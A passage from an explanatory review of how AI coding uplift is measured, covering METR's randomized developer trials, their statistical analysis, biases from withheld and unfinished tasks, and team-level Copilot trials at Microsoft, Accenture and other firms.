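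Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests, and they would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed. Some rejections were for poor style, but others were because the code broke other parts of the project or didn't solve the problem. The maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI. But the agents could not respond to comments, whereas a person normally would, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Current agents would probably score better, and METR suspects that better instructions would have fixed many of the faults.

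Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects often check for one particular solution, so they may reject other good ones. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where reviewers found it in only one of the 27 issues they checked.

Code that passes its tests may still need work before it can be merged. If both groups in a set-task experiment stop when the tests pass, the experiment overstates uplift only if the AI group leaves more of this work unfinished. METR's human solutions had already been through review, so they can't show how much work a person leaves unfinished when the tests first pass.

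*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to extend, before coding agents were widespread. Developers added a feature to a web application, and those with an AI assistant took 30.7% less time at the median. New developers then extended the finished programs without AI, not knowing which had been written with it. They were about equally fast on both kinds of code, and any difference was small and uncertain. With that generation of tools, the time saved does not seem to have come from making the code harder to extend. Repeating the second phase with code written by agents would be worth the cost.

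### Running a trial while AI is changing

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI changes human performance, many of them in biology. Several of the problems the interviewees described hardly arise in drug trials.

AI companies can change a model during a study without announcing it. One interviewee, working on a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If the model changes after half of the AI group has finished, the average result describes neither version. This is much less likely in an experiment that takes an afternoon than in one that takes three months, but recruiting enough people can take months too. The interviewees want companies to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

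People in the control group may secretly use AI, which makes uplift look too small. Paying for speed, as Peng and colleagues did, encourages people to work as hard as they would in a real job, but it also gives them a reason to cheat. Researchers can make cheating harder by lending participants laptops that block AI tools, or find out about it by letting participants admit it afterwards without losing their pay.

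Participants also know whether they have AI, because there is no convincing placebo for a coding agent as there is for a drug. Their expectations may lead them to work harder or give up sooner. Researchers can at least hide from graders which group each piece of work came from.

Skill at using AI also affects the results, and that skill keeps changing. None of Chen and colleagues' students had used a coding agent before, so experienced users might have gained more. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, habitual AI users had an estimated speed-up of 55.9%, though people for whom AI works well are also more likely to use it habitually.

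The tools available to control groups also change over time. Peng and colleagues' control group could search the web in 2022, but a control group allowed to do the same today would see AI-written answers at the top of many searches. If researchers keep updating what the control group may use, each study can show a modest uplift while the total gain since 2022 becomes very large. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend that every study state which earlier tools or ways of working AI is replacing.

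### A fixed bank of tasks

Some interviewees proposed shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the work of writing good ones. The libraries could also track uplift over time. Researchers would record once how long each task takes without AI, then have people do the same tasks with every new model.

This need not be expensive. Suppose the bank has fifty tasks that each take an hour with AI, and an engineer costs $150 an hour. One attempt at each task would cost $7,500, and three would cost $22,500. Getting a precise estimate is harder. If times vary as much as they did at Google and a different person makes each attempt, fifty attempts per model would leave the ratio of completion times between two models uncertain by about 30% either way. Three attempts per task would reduce this to about 17%. That would be enough to detect a doubling of people's speed, but a 10% increase could easily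 be missed.

People do a task faster the second time, so each model needs new participants, or at least people who have not seen that task. This makes uplift studies much harder to repeat than benchmarks. People recruited in 2027 will also probably be better at using AI than those recruited in 2025. To separate their skill from the model's improvement, researchers would have to test the old model again with the new participants, which doubles the cost and requires the old model to still be available.

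The times without AI are also hard to replace, because fewer and fewer programmers are willing to work that way. Researchers could instead compare each model only with the one before and multiply the results. Three successive gains of 1.3x would give a total of 2.2x. But the errors would compound too, and with the 30% uncertainty above, the interval for the total would be about 1.4x to 3.5x.

Even a well-run bank of tasks becomes less useful over time. Its tasks need clear instructions and answers that are easy to check, and AI companies train their models on this kind of work. Once a model can do a task alone, the experiment measures little more than how long it takes someone to give the model the instructions. The results might then show a fiftyfold uplift on tasks that take up almost none of a researcher's week. Replacing some of the tasks each year would keep the bank relevant, but someone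 would have to measure how long each new task takes without AI, and the participants may be out of practice at working that way.

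## Trials that randomize workers' own tasks

An experimenter can randomize AI access across tasks workers already plan to do instead of inventing tasks for them. Becker and colleagues did this in the METR trial that found a 19% slowdown. That result applies to early-2025 tools, not current ones. The design is still worth examining in detail because METR has since reused it with newer tools and most of the objections to it apply to any similar trial.

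### How the trial worked

METR recruited sixteen developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting new code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real issues from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and where possible split large ones into pieces of two hours or less. The developers forecast how long each issue would take them with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each issue, whether they could use AI. One developer, for example, listed a bug in a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function returned the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin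 toss assigned the issue to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

On issues randomized to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other issues, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They worked on the issues in any order, usually recorded their screens, and reported the hours they had actively worked. These hours included making any changes that reviewers asked for, so a finished issue was normally ready to merge. Developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited.

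Sixteen developers is a small sample, but each worked both with and without AI, so a fast developer shortens the times in both conditions and differences in skill mostly cancel out. If METR had instead given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, those differences would have made the estimate much less precise. Assuming a third of developers are at least 1.65 times as fast or as slow as the typical one, the confidence interval would run from about 39% less time to 63% more even if AI had no effect, however many tasks each person did. METR gives this loss of precision as a drawback of randomizing by person. But when tasks are randomized, a developer's work under one condition can affect her work under the other.

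### From hours to a percentage

Some issues took minutes and others many hours, so a few long tasks can dominate a simple average. Becker and colleagues therefore used the logarithm of time and fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain, such as a delay caused by an unexpected bug. Fitting the equation means finding the values of α, β and δ that bring it closest to the data.

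β is the effect of AI on the logarithm of task time. Adding a fixed amount to a logarithm multiplies the original number by a fixed factor, so β corresponds to the same percentage change for short tasks and long ones. In the trial, β was about 0.174. Since e^0.174 ≈ 1.19, tasks took 19% longer with AI, which would add about 4 minutes to a 20-minute task and 57 minutes to a five-hour one. The interval for β ran from about 0.02 to 0.33, or +2% to +39%. When β is small, it is close to the percentage change itself, so 0.05 means about 5%.

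Including the forecast makes the estimate more precise because it accounts for much of the difference in difficulty between tasks. The correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6. Developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the toss cannot have influenced them. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Average actual times were 34% higher with AI, but dividing 1.34 by 116/106 to adjust for the difference in difficulty reduces the increase to about 22%, close to the regression estimate.

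Using logarithms can also hide a change in average time. For example, a task might always take 60 minutes without AI, but with AI take 30 minutes in half of cases and 120 minutes in the other half. The average logarithm is the same with and without AI, so β is zero, although the average time with AI is 75 minutes. To read β as a change in average time, Becker and colleagues have to assume that AI does not change the spread of times in this way. If AI made work less predictable, their method would understate the extra hours.

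METR's percentages are changes in how long tasks take with AI, so a positive number means slower work. Its late 2025 estimate of −18% for some of the same developers means that their tasks took 18% less time with AI, though METR considers that estimate unreliable because of which people and tasks were missing from the data.

### Checks on the 19% figure

Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to see whether some flaw in the trial had produced the slowdown.

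| Possible flaw | Check | Increase in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misjudged their hours | Use the length of screen recordings instead | 25%, compared with 24% from self-reports on the same tasks |
| Developers abandoned hard tasks on one side | Keep only developers who finished every assigned task | 21% |
| Some code was still awaiting review | Add an hour of later changes to one side only, then to the other | 14% to 23% |
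| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Keep only developers who used similar editors on both sides | 24% |
| METR assigned 25 early issues by another method | Leave them out | 20% |

Cheating was also rare. In 54 recordings of work without AI, METR found three cases of somebody using it.

These checks make a simple mistake unlikely, but they all use data from the same sixteen developers. CMU Statistics' *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, which presents the data as a student exercise, notes that the trial has repeated observations from each developer and suggests a model that allows for differences between them. Becker and colleagues calculated the interval in several ways that account for this. Most gave similar results, but one, which treated both the developers and their tasks as random samples, gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval starts at only +2%, so a slightly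 wider one could include zero. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large speed-up for these developers than for a slowdown.

### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts who saw a description of the trial were further off. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted a cut of 38%.

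METR thought that people's poor estimates of their own speed-up were a much more robust finding than the slowdown, and considered giving them more prominence (METR, 2025). That seems right, since even the favourable end of the interval, +2%, is 22 percentage points from the developers' estimate afterwards.

The misjudgement may also help explain why AI slowed developers down even though they were free to ignore it whenever it didn't help. People who wrongly think a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop using it.

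Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks for which developers had forecast the largest savings, so the developers had some idea of where AI would help more. Their estimates after the trial were cruder than these forecasts because each developer gave a single number for all of their tasks, and some exit interviews took place as late as six weeks after their last task. METR had also told participants that they were joining a "Human Uplift Pilot", which may have hinted at the expected answer. The recorded times are still incompatible with a 20% saving, but the error may not be the same size in later surveys about other tools.

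### The work as a participant saw it

One participant maintains jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser. He did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI. He expected one of those nine, writing a large batch of tests, to take an hour, but it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. Cursor's agent didn't follow the conventions used in neighbouring files, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions. Eventually it produced three or four good tests in a row, but then it went wrong again and he had to start a new session.

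A single overrun is weak evidence, because nobody knows how long the tests would have taken by hand. He also misjudged how long tasks would take without AI. One took six minutes when he had estimated 20, and another took 90 minutes when he had estimated 60. But the overall result did not surprise him. Without AI, he was writing code for a project he knew well, and the screen recording kept him from getting distracted. With AI, repetitive work was more fun, but he didn't think it was faster.

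One developer said AI had saved him three hours on a feature of his version-control software that he had never used. Another wasted at least an hour on AI's attempts at a problem before solving it by hand. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the agent's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Becker and colleagues list the AI's unreliability as one of five likely causes of the slowdown, along with misplaced optimism, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They had too few tasks to confirm any one of these causes.

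### Criticisms and replies

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, makes the main statistical criticism. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, and order can affect speed. If they did the tasks without AI first, while fresh, and the AI tasks later, when tired, AI would look slower than it is. Work on one task can also affect how long the next one takes, which violates the usual assumption that a task's time depends only on its own assignment. Recht concludes that this design cannot measure speed-up precisely, and he would have preferred a plain report of averages and spreads.

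Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper, replied on Hacker News under the name narush. He agreed that the concern was valid and said METR had no evidence either way about whether it had happened. He also promised to release the data, which METR later did. The objection is serious for an estimate so close to zero. Still, letting developers choose the order biases the result only if they tended to place the two kinds of task differently, and a future trial could remove the problem by randomizing the order too.

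Recht also objects that the equation assumes AI changes everyone's speed by the same factor. This objection is less damaging, because random assignment still allows an estimate of the average effect on the logarithm of time when developers differ. They clearly did differ, and about a quarter of them seem to have been faster with AI, so the equation can't be used to predict how AI will affect an individual developer's speed.

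In *Not So Fast*, Newman (2025) examines whether developers did more thorough work with AI. They added 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks where they had it, which might mean they got more done in the extra time. METR replied that line counts vary wildly, that the difference was not statistically significant, and that a manual review found little difference in the work beyond perhaps a few more tests and comments. Developers who said their tasks had grown with AI also had a smaller slowdown than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

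Paying by the hour gave developers no financial reason to hurry, which could matter more with AI if their attention wandered while the agent worked. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each finished issue but feared that developers would split up their tasks or lower their standards. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that the slowdown occurred mainly because developers were still learning to use Cursor. Rush replied for Becker and colleagues that some earlier trials had found speed-ups among people with no more experience of their tools than these developers had with Cursor.

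A different criticism is that one trial is weak evidence of what other trials would find. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates the average effect across many similar trials, with different people and conditions but no better AI. A single trial cannot show how much results vary between trials, so the analysis uses the variation found in collections of trials in medicine and economics. The estimated probability that AI slows people down on average is 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. With the variation found in economics, the average effect could plausibly be anything from 55% less time to 193% more. These ranges depend heavily on the figures taken from other fields, and medical treatments may be a poor guide to coding tools. But the METR study's published interval leaves out variation between trials, so it is too narrow for applying the result elsewhere.

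### What the trial can and cannot show

The trial estimates something close to uplift on old tasks, for one kind of programmer and one generation of tools. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The issues were among the shorter tasks in their normal work and excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Becker and colleagues think their results are compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

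Research at an AI company differs from this setting in ways that probably favour AI. Newman gives the example of programming a small training experiment, which needs much less knowledge of a large existing project. Engineers there may also be more practised with the tools.

The trial also did not measure value uplift, because developers fixed their task lists in advance and could not switch to more valuable tasks. It did not measure effort either. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and some said that work felt easier with AI. If AI left them with more energy for other things, it could have been worth using even though tasks took 19% longer.

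By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate of AI's current effect, even for the same people working on the same projects.

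## Bias from task choice, scope and what counts as finished

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up trial to see how newer tools had changed the result. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks but did not trust the new result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI, which the trial required on about half of their tasks.

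### The follow-up trial

Ten of the sixteen original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more. Together they worked on 143 code repositories, including smaller and less mature ones from the new developers. The procedure was the same as before, except that METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

METR (2026) estimates that with AI, tasks took returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These are speed uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include no change in time. The returning developers' result is also hard to compare with the original 19% slowdown, because six of the original sixteen developers did not return.

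*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post on software development, objects to people sharing the 18% figure as proof of a productivity boost. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states fairly confidently that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. But the fuller account describes the data as very weak evidence for the size of any change, and it bases the view that AI now helps more on conversations with participants. Those conversations are also weak evidence, because developers in the original trial badly misjudged their own speed-up.

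### Missing developers

A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks of their own choosing. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse. If they are right about how much it helps them, the trial understates AI's average benefit.

The pay cut probably made this worse. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but expectations and pay changed at the same time, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

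Refusing to work without AI also doesn't prove that AI saves time. One participant compared doing too much work the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which could be a complaint about effort as much as speed.

### Withheld tasks

When METR surveyed developers in the trial, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because being randomly assigned to do them without AI would be too painful.

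Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, and AI halves the time on 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest. METR's method averages the logarithms of the times, so the typical task takes 0.5^(50/100) ≈ 0.71 times as long with AI, a saving of 29%. Now suppose she withholds 60% of the tasks that AI speeds up, leaving 20 of them and the other 50 tasks in the trial. The estimate becomes 0.5^(20/70) ≈ 0.82, a saving of only 18%. If she withheld every task that AI speeds up, AI would seem to have no effect.

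Random assignment does not prevent this bias, because the developer withholds tasks before they are randomized. The comparison between the tasks she submits is still fair, but those tasks are no longer typical of her work. Recruiting more developers who behave like her would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

The size of the bias depends on how much work is missing. The 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers, and the share of tasks they withheld could be much smaller. METR believes only a minority of developers and tasks are affected, which would limit the bias. But a few tasks can account for a lot of hours. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to 20, a speed uplift of 1.9. If she withholds that one task, the trial will find no effect.

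For these reasons, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on AI's benefit to these developers. This claim is more convincing for uplift on new tasks than on old tasks. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on the last task, it is a Cadillac task, and an estimate of uplift on old tasks should exclude it. Some participants did say they now attempted different types of tasks, chosen to suit AI's strengths.

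### A re-analysis of the released data

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post, uses METR's published data to examine how much AI's effect varies. Tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample, 12% less where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% less elsewhere. A separate model that let the effect differ between developers gave an average time saving of 7%, and 25% for the developer AI helped most.

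This somewhat supports METR's view of the bias, since AI seems to have helped more on the tasks where developers expected it to. But the evidence is weak, because TFD did not calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance, and chose the one-hour cut-off after finding that higher cut-offs tended to produce larger differences.

TFD also attempted a rough correction for the missing work by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the estimated saving from 6% to 20%. TFD presented the 20% figure as an illustration, not a best guess.

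No such correction can be reliable, because the withheld tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. Suppose a third of all tasks are missing, and AI reduces the time by 6% on the rest. The trial data would fit a 12% saving on the missing tasks as well as they fit a 90% saving, as in the developer's example of 2 hours instead of 20. The typical saving across all tasks would be 8% in the first case and 55% in the second.

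### Unfinished tasks

Some developers in the follow-up were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more serious problem for the experiment than withheld tasks because it happens after random assignment and so makes the two groups of tasks different.

Suppose a tool has no effect, and a developer has ten tasks to do with it and ten without it. She expects every task to take two hours, but two in each group would take eight. She finishes all ten tasks with AI but gives up on the two hard ones without it. The geometric mean time for finished tasks is then 2.6 hours with AI and 2 hours without it, so the tool appears to make tasks take 32% longer. Adjusting for her forecasts doesn't remove this bias, because the tasks she gave up on were harder than she had forecast.

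Becker and colleagues report that, in the original trial, developers failed to get to nearly the same number of tasks without AI (seven) as with it (six). Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because they were too hard, but a manual review found no sign that the rules on AI were the reason.

### Scope and quality

Even when developers finish a task, they may do more or less work on it with AI than without. Some participants in the follow-up told METR that the quality of their code differed between the two conditions, or that they wrote different amounts of documentation or tests. One developer in the original trial said he made some tedious changes with AI that he might otherwise have skipped.

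If AI leads people to do more work on a task, task times understate its benefit. For example, a developer might fix a bug in 60 minutes by hand. With AI she fixes it in 40 and spends another 20 on tests she wouldn't otherwise have written. The recorded times are equal, so her measured uplift is 1, although she has produced more. If the tests would have taken 40 minutes by hand, her uplift on the work she did with AI is 100/60, or about 1.7. Her value uplift is probably between the two, depending on how useful the tests are.

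The bias goes the other way if people accept worse code from AI. Code review limits this by making somebody else decide when the work is good enough. In the original trial, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smaller projects in the follow-up may have had less strict reviewers, or none. METR does not say whether quality was generally higher or lower with AI, so the direction of this bias is unknown.

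### Recording time when agents run in parallel

Developers who used coding agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. For example, a developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, do other work for the 50 minutes it runs, and then spend 15 minutes checking the result. She could record 75 minutes for the task, or only the 25 minutes she spent working on it. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, AI made it 25% longer by the first measure and 58% shorter by the second.

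Counting all 75 minutes makes AI look too slow if she did something useful during the wait, but counting only 25 leaves out any time she lost switching between tasks. If her other work is one of the trial's no-AI tasks, interruptions from the agent could also make that task take longer, which would make AI look better by comparison. A rule for recording time would make the figures consistent, but the time lost to interruptions would still be hard to measure.

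### Possible remedies

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. People may be more willing to give up AI for two days than for several months, and it is easier to check that they finish everything. But a two-day trial leaves out long projects, where agents may save the most time. Higher pay would not be very expensive. If tasks took two hours on average, as in the original trial, paying $150 an hour instead of $50 for 800 of them would cost another $160,000. However, the more time AI saves people, the more they would need to be paid to go without it.

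Researchers could also take tasks from a project's public list so that developers can't choose which ones to submit. This would miss a lot of work, since about half of the tasks in the original trial were not formally defined in the projects' repositories.

To keep the scope constant, developers could write down which tests and documentation a task needs before the task is randomized. This makes completion times easier to compare, but it excludes any benefit from the extra work that AI makes worthwhile. Reviewers who don't know how the code was written could grade its quality, which would show whether people had saved time by lowering their standards. Grading is slow, though, and reviewers may recognize AI-written code.

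Unfinished tasks should stay in the analysis. If a developer gives up after three hours, researchers know the task would have taken longer than that, and standard statistical methods can use that information. These methods usually assume that abandoned tasks are no harder than others that have already taken as long, which is doubtful when people give up because a task is hard. The correction can be large. METR also estimates AI models' *time horizons*, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that these horizons become 28% to 47% longer when the analysis accounts for people's failed attempts.

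When work is missing, researchers can at least calculate the range of possible results. Suppose the submitted tasks make up two thirds of the hours that all of a developer's tasks would take without AI, and AI saves 6% of those hours. If AI doesn't slow down the withheld tasks, it saves between 4% and 37% of the total, an uplift of 1.04 to 1.6. Researchers need to know how many hours are missing to calculate this range, so they should ask developers to list the tasks they withhold and forecast how long each would take without AI. Those forecasts would be imperfect, so the range would be approximate.

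*METR's developer productivity research* expresses doubt that anyone can still run an effective controlled experiment, since everyone now uses AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* also calls a repeat of METR's measurements unlikely. Both may be right about trials that require people to work without AI, but researchers can still compare newer AI with older AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave every participant eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes an AI model, which means giving an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8x.

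This design avoids several of the problems above because participants can't choose their tasks, nobody has to decide when the work is finished, and time spent waiting for an agent doesn't count. But the result comes from a single task, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The 1.8x could also exaggerate the practical difference between the models. If people using Opus 4.6 made little progress in their last few hours, a slightly faster program would count as a large time saving.

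Another option is to let each participant use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to take part.

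## Trials that randomize people or teams, and the effect of learning

An experimenter who randomizes AI access must choose what to assign it to, called the *unit of randomization*. The unit can be a task, as in METR's trials, or a person, a team or a period of time, and each choice has different weaknesses.

| Unit | Precision | Spillover between groups | Task selection | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
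| Task | High, because each person works both with and without AI | One task can affect the same person's next task | People withhold tasks they want to do with AI | Time saved on a given task |
| Person | Lower, because people differ a lot in output | Colleagues share AI's output | Less of a problem, but people may refuse to take part | Changes in what someone works on, and learning |
| Team | Lower still, because teammates resemble one another | Mostly stays inside the team | Less of a problem, but whole teams may refuse | Changes in how people divide and review work |
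| Time period | Depends mainly on the number of periods | Skills and code carry over into the next period | People save tasks for periods with AI | Quick effects of gaining or losing access |

Time periods are the least familiar unit to randomize. An employer could toss a coin each Monday to decide whether a department may use AI that week. Sometimes a government creates a similar comparison by accident. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 to estimate the short-term effects of losing access. But people who lose a tool for a few weeks may put off the work that needs it, so a short ban can't show how they would work without AI in the long run.

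### The cost of randomizing teams

Members of a team share a manager, a codebase and deadlines, so their output tends to rise and fall together. The eighth member of a team therefore tells researchers less than a first member of another team would. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in output that comes from differences between teams. If each team has *m* members,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

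Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independently assigned people who would provide the same precision. With teams of 8 and a within-team correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, so 400 developers give about as much precision as 235 assigned independently. The confidence interval is about 30% wider than if all 400 had been assigned independently.

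Adding teams increases the effective sample size much more than enlarging them. Those 400 developers make up 50 teams. Doubling the number of teams would raise the effective sample size from 235 to 470, but doubling the size of each team would raise it only to 320.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) contains 33 recommendations for trials like these. One is to choose the unit of randomization based on how people affect one another, so if teammates share AI's output, researchers should randomize teams. Another is to require strong evidence for new claims, with a *p*-value below 0.005. This means that if AI had no effect, fewer than 1 in 200 trials would produce a result at least as large by chance.

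Together, the two recommendations require large trials. Suppose AI raises output by 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between people. To have an 80% chance of meeting the standard, a trial would need about 600 people assigned independently, or about 1,000 assigned in teams of eight. Researchers need fewer people if they also record everyone's output before the trial and compare the changes, because this removes the effect of lasting differences between people. The guidelines draw on established practice in other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI studies.

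### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023. All three tested GitHub Copilot when it only suggested code as the programmer typed, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week, a rough proxy for work done.

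Microsoft's trial had 1,746 developers. The company randomized 616 of them individually and the rest in teams that averaged 6.2 members. Accenture randomized 320 developers individually. The manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers within about six weeks, but chose at random which teams it invited first.

Two weeks after Microsoft first emailed developers to invite them to use Copilot, only 8.5% had signed up. Reminders the following February raised this to 42.5%, but in April Microsoft ended the trial early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too. The two groups' use of the tool therefore differed substantially for only a short time. At Accenture, which also offered training, take-up levelled off at just over 60%.

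When invitations to use Copilot are randomized, a fair comparison is between everyone who received an invitation and everyone who did not. This measures the effect of offering the tool, called the *intention-to-treat effect*, which is small if few people accept. Comparing developers who used Copilot with those who didn't would be misleading, because they chose for themselves whether to use it.

To estimate the effect of use, Cui and colleagues treated the random invitation as an *instrument*, something that changes whether people use AI but has no other effect on their output. The basic calculation is

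effect of use = difference in output between the groups / difference in the share using AI

In what economists call an *encouragement design*, a trial invites or nudges people to use a tool but doesn't require it. If the invited group produces 4% more than the uninvited group and its share of users is 20 percentage points higher, using the tool raises output by 4% / 0.2 = 20%.

In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the invitation raised pull requests by 3.9%, and the estimated effect of use was 22%. The 3.9% was not distinguishable from zero, and neither was the 22%, because the division magnifies the uncertainty as well as the effect. Cui and colleagues therefore used a longer period, gave more weight to weeks when the two groups' use of Copilot differed most, and combined the results from the three companies. They found that using Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26%, with a 95% interval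 of about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer.

The interval is wide despite the sample of almost 5,000 developers because take-up was low and output varied enormously. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in more than 60% of the weeks in the data. The combined result has a p-value of about 0.01, which does not meet the guidelines' standard. The guidelines allow a looser standard for very large trials that researchers register in advance, but Cui and colleagues registered these trials afterwards.

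Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, but it is too uncertain to mean much on its own. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

The 26% figure applies to developers who took up Copilot because they were invited, and other developers might have gained more or less. It is also valid only if the invitation affected output solely by getting developers to use Copilot. Microsoft's email promoted the tool as a way to be more productive, and Accenture asked managers to encourage their teams to adopt it. If this encouragement itself made people work harder, the estimate is too high.

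### Giving AI to scattered individuals

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. These workers weren't specifically researchers, but the trial shows that randomizing individuals can miss some effects.

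Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, down from almost 12. Their time in meetings did not change, even though they used the tool most often there. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with access. Workers with more such colleagues saved slightly more time on email, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had the tool. A trial that gave the tool to whole teams would better test whether they reorganize their work.

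Dillon and colleagues also estimate that regular users, meaning people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week. They divided the 1.3 hours by the difference in the share of regular users between the two groups, about 36 percentage points. This attributes all of the time saved to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users saved time too.

Researchers can also randomize who is on a team. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) recruited people online and randomly assigned them to work with either another person or an AI agent. This design shows the effect of replacing a colleague with AI rather than the effect of giving AI to an existing team.

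### How AI trials leak

In a trial that lasts for months, some of the control group will probably use AI anyway. Suppose AI raises output by 30%, and 80% of the invited group and 30% of the control group use it. The two groups will differ by only 15% of normal output, half the true effect. Researchers can recover the 30% by dividing this gap by the difference in use, 50 percentage points, but only if they know who used AI. Dillon and colleagues had records for Copilot but not for other chatbots, which workers in both groups could use. Their trial therefore measured what Copilot added to whatever AI people already had.

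The guidelines recommend logging both groups' AI use, making the intention-to-treat effect the main result, and reporting the effect of AI use as a check. This is sensible because the intention-to-treat effect doesn't depend on who counts as a user. But as more of the control group uses AI, readers can learn less from that effect about working without AI.

AI companies may also release a new model during a trial. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The researchers let participants use it, but only 11% did, and it had no significant effect on the results. Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison can remain fair if everyone gets an update at once, but not if some people get it earlier.

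The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, which works well for short trials. A six-month trial, however, could end up testing a model that most people outside the trial have already replaced, which would give participants another reason to break the rules. Researchers who allow updates should at least record which version produced each piece of work.

People with AI can also share its output with teammates who don't have it. Suppose AI makes its users 20% more productive, and the code they share makes teammates without AI 5% more productive. The trial would then measure a gain of about 14% (1.20/1.05 ≈ 1.14) instead of 20%. But if AI users submit more code, teammates without AI may spend more time reviewing it and less on their own work, which would make the trial overstate the gain. Randomizing whole teams avoids most of both problems, unless the teams depend on each other.

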